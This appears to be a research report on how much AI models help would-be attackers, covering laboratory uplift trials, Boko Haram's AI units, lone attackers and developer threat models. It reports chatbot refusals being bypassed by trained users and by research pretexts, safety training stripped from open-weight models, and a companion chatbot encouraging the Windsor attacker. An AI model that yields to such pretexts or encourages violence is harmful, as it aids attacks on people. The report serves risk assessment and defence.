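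Other tests do not measure people's skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in 2025 that models with tools such as web search could increasingly produce workable laboratory methods. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine method for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments, and the model came up with a new method. The result is impressive evidence of the quality of the model's ideas, but it doesn't show what a novice could do with them.

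Tests of automation may eventually be more relevant to novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. A model that could run real laboratory equipment would make the user's manual skill much less important. But a simulation has no contaminated samples or broken machines unless someone programs them in, so success in one would not show that the model could handle a real laboratory.

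It is hard to predict how a repeat of the Active Site trial would turn out. Forecasters who knew the original results gave a median prediction that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that these forecasts could be too low, at least for the steps where bad advice caused failures. *SecureBio's GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes no distinct jump in biological capability with OpenAI's latest model, but the more relevant comparison is with mid-2025 models, which are several generations older.

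The same forecasters initially gave a median probability of 0.3 percent that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. After they learned the results, their median fell to 0.2 percent. They said it would be 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of people without it. In their judgement, then, making novices five times as successful in the laboratory would raise the danger to roughly double their initial estimate. This would make sense if much of the danger comes from accidents and skilled people, or if novices who succeed in the laboratory still face other barriers.

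### What the trials leave out

The trials measured what one person with a model can do when someone else provides nearly everything an organization would. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, supplied the premises, equipment and materials, and paid people to take part. Participants did not have to raise money or hide their work. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one working process, because the researchers had separated them.

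Like members of a secret group, the participants couldn't ask other people for help. Aum's scientists, for example, had nobody outside the cult to consult. A model should be most useful to people this isolated, so the modest benefit in the trial counts somewhat against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could replace a knowledgeable colleague. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, and no evidence about whether AI could help a group divide its work or keep going after a setback.

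The trial still offers a little evidence about the value of having more people. Producing a virus required growing cells first, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core sequence. In the internet group, 12 percent produced a virus and 18 percent assembled the DNA. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about 2 percent should have done both, but 6.6 percent did, so a few people seem to have been good at all three tasks.

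If five people were picked at random from the internet group, the chance that at least one of them completed all the core tasks would be 1 − 0.934⁵, or about 29 percent. If the five could also combine their results, so that one person's DNA could be used with another's virus, the chance would rise to about 36 percent. Five novices without AI who combined their results would therefore be more than five times as likely to succeed as one, which is a bigger gain than the trial's estimates for AI allow. Most of that gain comes from having five chances to find a gifted person, and only a small part from sharing the work.

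This calculation supports the organizational view less than it first appears to, because it shows that recruiting more people helps but doesn't show that managing them well does. It also leaves out what the five might teach each other, their possible quarrels, and the risk that one of them would reveal the project. Recruits may also leave. Even though the project was legal and paid by the hour, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. In a secret group, each such person would be an outsider who knew about the project.

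Running the trial took a lot of organization too. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and one of the trial's senior authors, thinks the main barrier to more trials is finding talented people, especially those good at running operations, rather than money. An attacker wouldn't need to recruit 153 strangers or satisfy ethics boards, so the trial doesn't measure what an attack would take. It does show that capable models had not made a complicated laboratory project easy to run in 2025, even for experts working openly.

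### A trial of teams and AI

Researchers could test the disagreement about organization much more directly by having some participants work alone and others in teams of four, and giving AI to half the individuals and half the teams. Everyone would attempt the same harmless project, such as getting ordinary laboratory bacteria to make several batches of a coloured protein of consistent quality. The project should have linked stages, so that early mistakes cause trouble later, and be easy enough that a lone novice sometimes succeeds.

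The three views predict different patterns of success. **The numbers here are invented.**

| If this view is right | Alone, no AI | Alone, with AI | Team, no AI | Team, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization is the bottleneck | 20% | 23% | 50% | 70% |
| Model capability is the bottleneck | 20% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| AI can do the work of an organization | 20% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

If organization is the bottleneck, teams should do much better than individuals, and AI should mainly help the teams. If model capability is the bottleneck, AI should help everyone by about the same proportion, and working in a team should add little. If AI can replace an organization, one person with AI should do about as well as a team without it, and a team should gain little from AI because it already has what AI provides.

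Directly comparing one person with a team of four would be misleading, because the team has four times as many hours and four chances of including someone gifted. The researchers could correct for this with the calculation used for the five imaginary novices. They would combine the results of people who worked alone into random groups of four and see how often such a group would have succeeded without ever meeting. Only the amount by which real teams did better than these groups would count as a benefit of organization. If real teams did worse, coordinating would have hindered them more than it helped.

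With 60 individuals and 60 teams in each condition, the trial would need 600 people. Scaling Active Site's costs in proportion gives about $7.5 million, though the trial would probably cost less because most of the expense is fixed. Even 600 people might not be enough. Testing whether AI helps teams more than individuals means comparing two differences, each subject to chance, and this takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of AI of the same size. Scoring each stage of the project, instead of only success or failure, would make better use of participants and avoid another floor effect.

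For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI. The interviewees said that AI strains the usual assumptions of an experiment because models change quickly, users get better at using them, and it is hard to keep the two groups apart. In the Active Site trial, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks after the start and the AI group got access to it, while four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. Paskov and colleagues report remedies that include shared collections of tasks and testing systems with fixed versions, so that later trials can repeat earlier ones. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model.

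Participants also need to know how to use the models. Most specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, thought that participants in safety trials should have AI training or experience. Many had seen people use the models less than expected, and some had seen people rely on them too much. Training matters even more in a trial of teams, because a trial in which four people each ask a chatbot separate questions doesn't test whether AI can coordinate them. Some teams should have AI agents that keep shared records and plan the work.

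Variations on the trial could test particular claims about organization. To imitate the compartments of a secret programme, the researchers could allow only one member to talk to the people working on the next stage, then see whether AI makes up for the lost contact. They could replace a member halfway through to see whether a model's records preserve what that person knew. They should also include teams of trained biologists, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that they would gain the most. METR warns that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the work is new.

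A poor result for the teams would not refute the organizational view, because the groups its supporters have in mind spend years learning to work together, and strangers can't do that in eight weeks. Supporters would find it much harder to explain a trial in which lone novices with AI regularly matched teams of trained people on a project with many linked stages.

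## How armed groups and lone attackers have used AI

Members of an established armed group have often worked together for years, and a laboratory trial with strangers cannot reproduce that experience. How these groups use AI is therefore useful evidence about the role of organization. Until mid-2026, however, most researchers thought that armed groups were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda.

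### Why researchers expected slow adoption

The counter-terrorism researcher David Wells took this view in September 2025. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize a "technological determinism" that treats violent extremists of every kind as swift and skilled adopters of new technology. The Combating Terrorism Center's May 2026 article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* predicts that AI will make terrorists more efficient rather than give them new abilities. For example, a group can already study a target remotely, and AI might help it do so faster with a digital model of the site. But the article also says AI allows research on targets and methods that ordinary search engines could not support, and it is hard to distinguish greater efficiency from a new ability.

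There were good reasons to expect armed groups to adopt AI slowly. A question typed into a chatbot goes to a foreign company, which can keep it and give it to the police. A movement that claims religious authority may not want its members taking advice from an American chatbot. Experienced fighters may doubt that a chatbot's answers would be useful in their war, and many live where internet access is poor or absent. Armed groups also tend to keep using methods that work.

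The reasons to expect armed groups to adopt AI slowly were stronger than the evidence that they did. Groups publish their propaganda, but only the user and the AI company can see what someone asks a chatbot. Researchers who looked online would therefore have found mostly propaganda, whatever else the groups were doing.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by CSIS on 10 July 2026, predicted that terrorists would use commercial AI opportunistically and that the result would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A University of Cambridge study published the same day described an armed group that had been using commercial AI in its operations for some time.

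### What former members of Boko Haram described

Boko Haram is an Islamist insurgency that emerged in north-eastern Nigeria in the early 2000s. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State's global network, and JAS. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million.

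Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. ADF Magazine describes them as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) she explains that people would not have talked to her about AI without the trust she had built up. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. (Some press reports give earlier dates, perhaps because much of the AI use that the interviewees described took place in 2024.)

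According to accounts summarized in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign operatives came to ISWAP's camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers provided laptops, set up accounts and helped afterwards. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that one former member remembered the trainers using a projector to show senior members how a chatbot worked. JAS also received training, but from different jihadist contacts.

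Both factions then created specialist AI units, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people each. Members queried the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other people. They also managed the subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* says the factions chose trusted people from senior technical and operational jobs, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers.

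Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They sent their questions to a commander or to the AI unit, which consulted a model and sent back the answer. Leaders limited access to control how members used AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

The units used ordinary commercial products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The models refused some requests, but trained users sometimes got past the refusals.

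Former members described AI use before, during and after operations. Before an attack, the units asked AI for help identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons and improving explosives. During an attack they asked about changes in tactics, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. One man recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it was sometimes better to send 20.

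Many of Boko Haram's questions to AI were ones an officer might ask an experienced colleague. In *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" and says the group understood it as a general-purpose technology. She argues that public discussion has paid too much attention to catastrophic weapons and too little to this kind of everyday help.

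### Eighteen deaths in training

In the most detailed account, trenches around a Nigerian army base had stopped ISWAP fighters who attacked on motorcycles. Commanders asked a chatbot how to get across. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the idea was to copy jumps from a film. Eighteen fighters died practising the jump and eight mastered it. The group then attacked again and reportedly crossed the trenches.

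"Trial and error can kill you," another former fighter told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." But in the motorcycle case, the group still needed a great deal of fatal trial and error even with AI. The chatbot could describe a technique, but riding a motorcycle over a trench is a physical skill that fighters had to practise. ISWAP could use the advice because it had motorcycles, somewhere to train, and enough fighters willing to carry on after others had died, whereas a fatal crash would have ended a lone attacker's effort.

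The story is also hard to confirm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) tentatively matches it to an assault on the town of Kukawa in November 2024, in which attackers on motorcycles crossed defensive trenches. A Nigerian news report from the time does not mention AI, which is unsurprising, since a reporter would have had no way of knowing. Its headline has the state governor praising the army for a "decisive defeat" of Boko Haram. If this was the same assault, the jump may have worked and the attack failed anyway. (A governor has reasons to call any battle a victory, of course.)

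### How much the testimony can establish

The study is much better evidence that Boko Haram adopted AI than that AI made it more dangerous. Members of two rival factions, trained by different people, described similar units and similar rules about who could use the tools, so it seems unlikely that they all invented the arrangement. Graig Klein, another terrorism researcher, told France 24 that the findings support his own work. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that they also match hers, which found terrorists using AI to conduct surveillance, choose targets and get basic advice on bombs.

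Juelich did not measure uplift or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members said that their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. But they were recalling events from months or years earlier and could not know how the same operations would have gone without a chatbot.

The involvement of human teachers is the biggest obstacle to judging how much AI helped. Islamic State operatives brought practical experience to Nigeria along with the laptops, and Boko Haram had its own experienced bomb-makers. If a bomb improved after the trainers' visit, the improvement may have come from the chatbot, the visitors, the group's own practice or some combination. An interviewee who saw only the AI unit's answer could not have known how much of it came from a specialist there.

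It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to the tactical lesson. Losing 60 fighters out of 200 would make most commanders consider sending fewer next time, and armies have long understood the value of small units. AI may have helped the group draw the lesson sooner or plan the smaller attacks better. It may also have given a junior commander an authority to cite when arguing with superiors, which could be valuable in a strict hierarchy even if the advice was ordinary.

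According to ASIS International, Juelich argues in one passage of the study that improvements in recruitment, intelligence, buying parts and communication reinforced one another. She argues that together they made possible complex operations, such as drone attacks on several sites at once, which would have been "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This claim is stronger than those she makes elsewhere, but it is compatible with her caution there, because an operation that needs several improvements does not necessarily need AI for any of them. If AI did contribute to each, the combined effect could be large even though each contribution was modest. For example, if four independent stages each became 20 percent more likely to succeed, the chance of overall success would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

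People who had left the group may also have had reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting to seem important or to tell the interviewer what she wanted to hear. The twenty-seven interviewees were a small part of a large insurgency, and technical specialists would have seen more AI use than most members. But specialists were the right people to ask about a tool that ordinary fighters could not use.

The companies told the New York Times that their safeguards had improved considerably since 2024, and the study did not test the newest ones. The testimony may therefore overstate how easily a group could get help today. Because the models have also improved, it may understate how useful that help would be.

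### An organization around a chatbot

Boko Haram's experience strongly supports the view that organization is the bottleneck. The group brought in teachers, chose experienced people, gave them equipment and built a routine for getting advice to the commanders who needed it. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive capacity. A bomb-maker knows what to ask about explosives and can often recognize a bad answer, and the unit connects that person to the rest of the organization. HSToday points out that such a unit also helps the group keep the ability when a member dies or leaves.

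The groups learned to use chatbots from human teachers. Foreign operatives made repeated and presumably dangerous journeys to teach them in person, even though anyone who can type can ask a chatbot how to use it. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading between jihadist groups through the same connections that earlier spread weapons skills and drone knowledge. Groups without such connections may therefore learn more slowly.

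The case is also a problem for the organizational view, because the unit was cheap and quick to build. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and the training started around 2023. By comparison, the PLO took almost two decades to adopt suicide bombing. At a typical price of $20 a month, subscriptions for a unit of 20 people would cost $400 a month. If a poor insurgency in a remote region can set up such a unit within a year or two, the organizational capacity to use AI is probably not scarce among established armed groups.

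The AI unit also solved several problems that were expected to slow adoption. Only its members needed laptops and a connection, so a fighter without internet access could still get an answer. Limiting the number of users also meant that fewer people might expose the group by typing something careless. On religious objections, one former commander told Juelich that "God has helped us, and so will AI".

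However, an organization's control over access to AI does not prove that people needed the organization to make AI useful. Leaders restricted the tools partly to keep oversight, and this may have made the tools less useful. When two or three people relay a question and its answer, they can leave out important details from the question or warnings from the answer. Letting every fighter use a chatbot might have produced better advice, but also more leaks and more independent-minded subordinates.

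There is no comparison with a similar group that used AI without trainers or a special unit, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the models and how much from these arrangements. We can conclude only that the models and the arrangements worked together in a group that already had weapons, territory to operate in and experienced people.

### Whether other groups will follow

Boko Haram may not be typical. Juelich describes it as one of the most adaptable armed groups, and ISWAP had help from the Islamic State. She thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organization spreads technical skills across its provinces. Her inference is reasonable, but she has interviewed members of only one movement.

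Groups with access to the same technology have also made different choices. Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How are terrorist organizations using AI?") contrasts the Islamic State, which treats AI as a tool for immediate use, with al-Qaeda, which takes a longer view. The difference follows their broader strategies. If it lasts, it would be evidence that a group's leaders and habits affect adoption even when anyone can get the product, but it wouldn't show which group will benefit more.

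Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* interprets the Nigerian case as AI making existing violence more efficient rather than creating new kinds of violence. The researchers who expected slow adoption underestimated how quickly an armed group would use AI in its operations, but nothing in the study contradicts their belief that AI would mostly help with familiar kinds of attack.

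Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, which Juelich regards as a warning. But its use of AI remained conventional, and the reason is unclear from the interviews. The models may have been unhelpful, the materials may have been out of reach, or the leaders may have preferred methods that already worked. Many people in the AI units also had backgrounds in guns, bombs and engines. If prior knowledge matters as much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks, they would have been much worse at judging a model's answers about biology than its answers about those subjects.

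### People acting alone

Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, expected AI to matter more to lone attackers than to organized groups, even though a lone attacker has no AI unit and no comrades to test a chatbot's advice. Computer Weekly quotes his argument that a chatbot could give technical advice that would otherwise require "a specialist human contact". Groups often have such specialists already, so they have less to gain from a chatbot. Hall added that the gains "may be incremental rather than dramatic".

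There was little evidence either way when Hall wrote. LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning* reports that in 2025 he knew of only one case in which a chatbot had discussed planning an attack. He acknowledged that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI could mean the whole issue was "overblown".

The number of known cases has risen a lot since then. Clara Broekaert, who had criticized exaggerated fears of terrorist innovation, found in an article with Lucas Webber that plots involving commercial AI increased significantly in 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, the plotters used it to learn faster, picture how an attack might unfold and get interactive, step-by-step guidance.

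Tech Against Terrorism, which DW describes as an online watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, tests how AI models respond to terrorist requests and tracks real incidents. Its tracker lists more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths in total.

This death count includes everyone who died in an attack whose perpetrator used AI, even if the AI contributed nothing important, so it doesn't measure AI's effect. It will also grow as chatbots become more common. If 60 percent of young adults use a chatbot, about 60 percent of young attackers will probably have used one, even if it has no effect on their attacks. Police have also learned to look for chat records, so they now find cases they would have missed a few years ago.

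Four cases illustrate how much the role of AI can vary.

| Case | Reported use of AI | What happened | Whether AI was necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Talking to a chatbot about killing Queen Elizabeth II | Police stopped a man with a crossbow; nobody was hurt | Not for the method; possibly for his resolve |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Asking ChatGPT about explosives | The attacker shot himself as his vehicle blew up; seven people had minor injuries | Probably not |
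| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Researching explosives with an AI chat program | The attacker died and four people were injured | Probably not |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Possible planning of a school attack, according to police | Police arrested a teenager before any attack | Unknown |

Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, had received encouraging replies from a chatbot on a companion app, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. He did not need technical help with the weapon. If the app made a difference, it did so by strengthening his intent, which would have affected the attempt rate rather than the chance of success. Tests of whether a model knows dangerous facts would not detect this kind of influence. But Chail also had serious mental health problems and a grievance of his own, and nobody can say whether he would have gone to the castle without the app.

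The man who blew up a rented vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas was a serving special forces soldier. Las Vegas police published some of his questions to ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. Someone with his training could almost certainly have found the same information with a search engine, though AI may have saved him some time.

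The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs did much more damage. The bomber had consulted an AI program about explosives, according to a federal complaint. Prosecutors also accused a second man, who died in custody before a trial, of supplying large quantities of material and visiting the bomber's home to experiment with him. If the accusation is true, another person provided the materials, company and practical experience that a chatbot could not.

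Too little is public about the Montreal case to judge it. Most details remain confidential, according to ICCT, and the police have alleged only that the teenager used AI in possibly planning an attack.

AI can also make an attack more likely even when the same information is available elsewhere. Someone who would have given up after a week of confusing websites might keep going with a chatbot's help and carry out an attack. Investigators can seldom recognize such a case because they can see what an attacker read but not what he would have done without AI. A chatbot's wrong or overconfident advice may also ruin a plan that would have worked, and nobody hears about the failure if the attacker is never caught.

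In these four physical attacks and plots, the attackers used AI as an adviser or companion, and they still had to get the materials, build the weapon and carry out the attack themselves. In hacking, by contrast, there is at least one good example of a person using AI agents to do what used to take a team.

### How the harm compares

Seventy deaths over about 30 cases is an average of a little more than two per case. Nobody but the attackers died in the four cases described above, so a few deadlier attacks probably account for much of the total. Lone attackers could kill that many people long before chatbots existed. The Norwegian who taught himself to build a bomb killed 77 people in a single day in 2011, 69 of them in a shooting.

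Armed groups kill far more people than lone attackers do. *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (Egbejule, 2026) cites the Global Terrorism Index, which counted 750 terrorism deaths in Nigeria in 2025, up from 513 in 2024. These figures cover every terrorist group in the country, not only Boko Haram.

The increase can't be attributed to AI, because Boko Haram's factions were already using AI in 2024, when the number of deaths was much lower, and deaths in a war depend on many other things, such as where the army is deployed and whether rival factions are fighting each other. A real effect could also be too small to see in these figures. If AI had made the groups 10 percent deadlier in 2024, it would have caused about 50 of the 513 deaths, far fewer than the 237 by which the total changed from one year to the next.

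Modest help to a large group may matter more than substantial help to individuals. If AI made Nigeria's armed groups 10 percent deadlier than in 2025, that would mean 75 more deaths a year, about as many as Tech Against Terrorism's tracker records across all its cases. The 10 percent is an invented figure, and the true effect could be close to zero. But the tracker's total very likely overstates the deaths that depended on AI, since AI may not have been essential to every attack.

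This comparison applies to conventional violence, where established groups already know how to kill and AI can make them somewhat better at it, and it doesn't show how likely a single catastrophic attack is. The people in the tracker mostly wanted to shoot, stab or bomb, and Boko Haram used AI in a war it was already fighting, so neither case shows what happens when someone seriously tries to use a model to make a weapon of mass destruction.

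## What threat models should track

Before anyone can misuse a model, its developer has to decide whether to release it, so threat models describe attackers who may not exist yet. A typical frontier safety policy commits the developer to adding safeguards once a model can significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The developer can test the model, but how much it helps depends on who is using it.

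### Attackers in the developers' policies

Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the published policies of twelve developers as of 21 April 2026, and the descriptions vary a great deal.

| Developer | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor" |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | No description |
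| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors, experts, terrorists | "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | No description | No description |

The start-up Magic describes its attacker most specifically, as a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to break critical infrastructure. Most of the other developers are vague. "Well-resourced", for example, could mean $50,000 or $50 million. A few mention teams or cells but describe them by size, skill or money, not by whether the members can divide work, replace a colleague or recover from a failure.

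This vagueness affects the tests. A common way to score a model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt works 5 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, pass@5 is about 23 percent and pass@100 is over 99 percent. As Zhang points out, the realistic value of *k* depends on how much time and money the attacker has. It also depends on whether the attacker can pick out the few good answers among a hundred, which may take an expert.

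DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, have largely not described the attackers they worry about. They have more reason to do so than most developers, because they cannot withdraw a released model if they guess wrong about who will misuse it.

Some of the main policies have changed since the survey. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, the one about replacing a scarce specialist on "a well-resourced team". The example of such a team in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. The policy compares what the team could do using the model with what it could have done using the best models of 2023.

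For this threshold, Anthropic assumes an organization that already has money and staff and lacks only expertise. It also calls scarce expertise the "primary barrier" to such weapons, which takes a side in the debate about bottlenecks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could object that the Soviet programme had plenty of experts. The policy's table of thresholds still has no entry for cyberattacks, although Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of hacking with AI.

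Anthropic considers organized attackers when it tests its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system, finished in October, for finding ways past the company's own filters. One aim was to stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams".

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This criterion is close to a measure of substitution, since it partly concerns how little human work an attack needs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework because it no longer fitted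 the systems the company was building.

Zhang's survey used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), although version 3.1 came out four days before the survey's cutoff. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update adds warning levels below the critical ones and requires stricter security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

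Governments have started to use capability thresholds too. A June 2026 US executive order directs agencies to secretly test the cyber capabilities of advanced models and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model".

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's remedy is to describe every imagined attacker by the same six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning what the attacker can do with an AI model, from typing prompts to retraining it
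- domain knowledge, meaning what the attacker already knows about the weapon or type of attack
- organizational capacity
- infrastructure, meaning the equipment, premises and computers the attacker can already use
- money, which determines what else the attacker could buy
- time, including preparation

The matrix has four tiers for infrastructure and five for each of the other five dimensions, so it can distinguish 12,500 kinds of attacker (5⁵ × 4). The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang based them partly on a study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers run from under a day to more than six months.

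The tiers of organizational capacity each add one feature to the tier below.

| Tier | People | New feature |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed | 1 to 4 | None; the same few people do everything |
| Group | About 4 to 12 | Informal leadership |
| Specialized | 12 to 30 | Defined roles |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command |
| Institutional | 100 or more | Knowledge that remains when members leave |

The middle three tiers come from Joshua Kilberg's model of how terrorist groups organize themselves. Kilberg applied it to 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database, covering 1970 to 2007, and sorted them by leadership, specialized roles and central command. Zhang took the lowest tier from research on lone attackers and added the highest for organizations more complex than any in Kilberg's scheme.

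Kilberg's cases are evidence that armed groups take these forms, but they don't show that a group in a higher tier is more dangerous. Zhang bases that claim on Asal and Rethemeyer's finding that larger and better-connected groups kill more people. The tiers also tie structure to headcount, but AI agents may separate the two. One person whose agents have fixed roles and keep permanent records has some features of an institution but still belongs in the lowest tier.

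Different people may also rate the same attacker differently. For example, Zhang describes a radicalized microbiology graduate with little experience of AI beyond consumer products. This description fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang puts the graduate in the second, which is for people who run their own models. A one-tier difference can matter because a developer that expects attackers to run their own models has to test what happens when someone tampers with the safeguards.

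### Four attackers on one scale

The matrix is easier to judge when applied to real cases. Zhang places Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme in the top tier for money, at about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The other ratings below are judgements based on the case histories, and many could reasonably move by a tier. The insider is the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, and the solo operator is the French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic caught.

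| Attribute | Large cult | Lone insider | Insurgent AI unit | Solo cyber operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | No such AI existed | No such AI existed | Basic; uses commercial chatbots | Basic to advanced; directs AI agents |
| Domain knowledge | Good in chemistry, poor with bacteria | Expert | Skilled with guns and bombs | Unclear |
| Organizational capacity | Institutional, with a small weapons team | Siloed | Group or specialized, within a much larger force | Siloed |
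| Infrastructure | Extensive | Privileged; an army laboratory | Dedicated; weapons and territory | General, plus stolen AI access |
| Money | Over $10 million | Probably very little | Low for the unit itself | Probably low |
| Time | Years | Days to months | Years | About a month |

Aum's organizational rating depends on which members one counts. The cult as a whole belongs in the highest tier, but only about a dozen people carried out its crimes, which puts the weapons work two or three tiers lower. A model could have given them engineering advice and a second opinion. The usefulness of that advice would have depended largely on whether Aum's leaders listened to bad news, and the matrix has no attribute for that.

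AI makes the least difference for the insider, who needed little outside help. The matrix includes his access to a laboratory but not his motive. Many of his colleagues who never hurt anyone would have had almost the same ratings.

AI gives the insurgent unit quick technical and tactical advice that members can pass on to commanders. Islamic State trainers taught the unit to use the tools, but the matrix doesn't record such connections. A group with visiting teachers can therefore have the same ratings as one that has to work everything out alone.

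The solo operator gains the most from agents, doing work that would once have taken a team, but belongs in the same organizational tier as someone with no agents. The technical sophistication attribute captures part of the difference, because its third tier covers people who build automated systems around a model. However, it measures the person's skill with AI, not how much work the agents do.

Intent is the most important omission. Zhang set out to classify capacities, so leaving it out was deliberate. The omission is reasonable when designing a test, because a developer can assume a hostile user, but less so when estimating risk. A profile with alarming ratings may describe nobody, and the attempt rate depends on how many people both fit a profile and want to attack.

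### Whether the model will help

This report's definition of model capability excludes refusals, so a model's willingness to help a hostile user is a separate possible bottleneck. Tech Against Terrorism, the organization behind the tracker of AI-assisted plots, thinks this bottleneck matters most in the near term and that almost nobody measures it.

In July 2026 the organization published a pilot benchmark based on nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had identified. About a third of the responses offered more useful help than a web search to someone building a weapon or planning to kill many people. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Another 15 percent of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway.

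Refusals depended heavily on the reason the user gave. The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 percent of the same requests when the user claimed to be doing research.

Refusals also depended on the subject. The models refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives, but they complied with about two-thirds of requests about staying hidden, planning with agents and running operations autonomously. This matters for the bottleneck question because a group's members usually handle secrecy and planning. Developers seem to have put stronger safeguards on knowledge of weapons than on help with organizing, which is the more important of the two if organization is the bottleneck.

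The headline figure is raised by two of the 27 models, from which outsiders had deliberately removed the safety training. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model gave the same number of responses and those two almost always gave real help, the figure for the other 25 would be about 28 percent. With roughly 90 responses per model, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

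The pilot's biggest limitation is that each test was a single question and answer. A real user can ask again, so the results probably understate what a determined person would get. The gap may be larger for a group, because members can teach one another how to use a model, as Boko Haram's units did. But a company that hosts its own model can notice repeated attempts and close the account. The pilot didn't test that, or whether anyone could have carried out the advice.

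Model refusals can be the bottleneck only while the most capable models stay on their developers' servers, where refusal behavior is one of the easiest factors to change. Refusals stop being an obstacle once people can download an equally capable open-weight model that someone has already modified not to refuse.

### What each view would measure

People who disagree about the bottleneck should also want different measurements.

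| View | What developers could measure | What governments could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Organization is the bottleneck | How much AI helps teams on projects with linked stages; signs that one account serves a whole group | Trainers moving between groups; recruitment of specialists; purchases and premises; recovery after failures |
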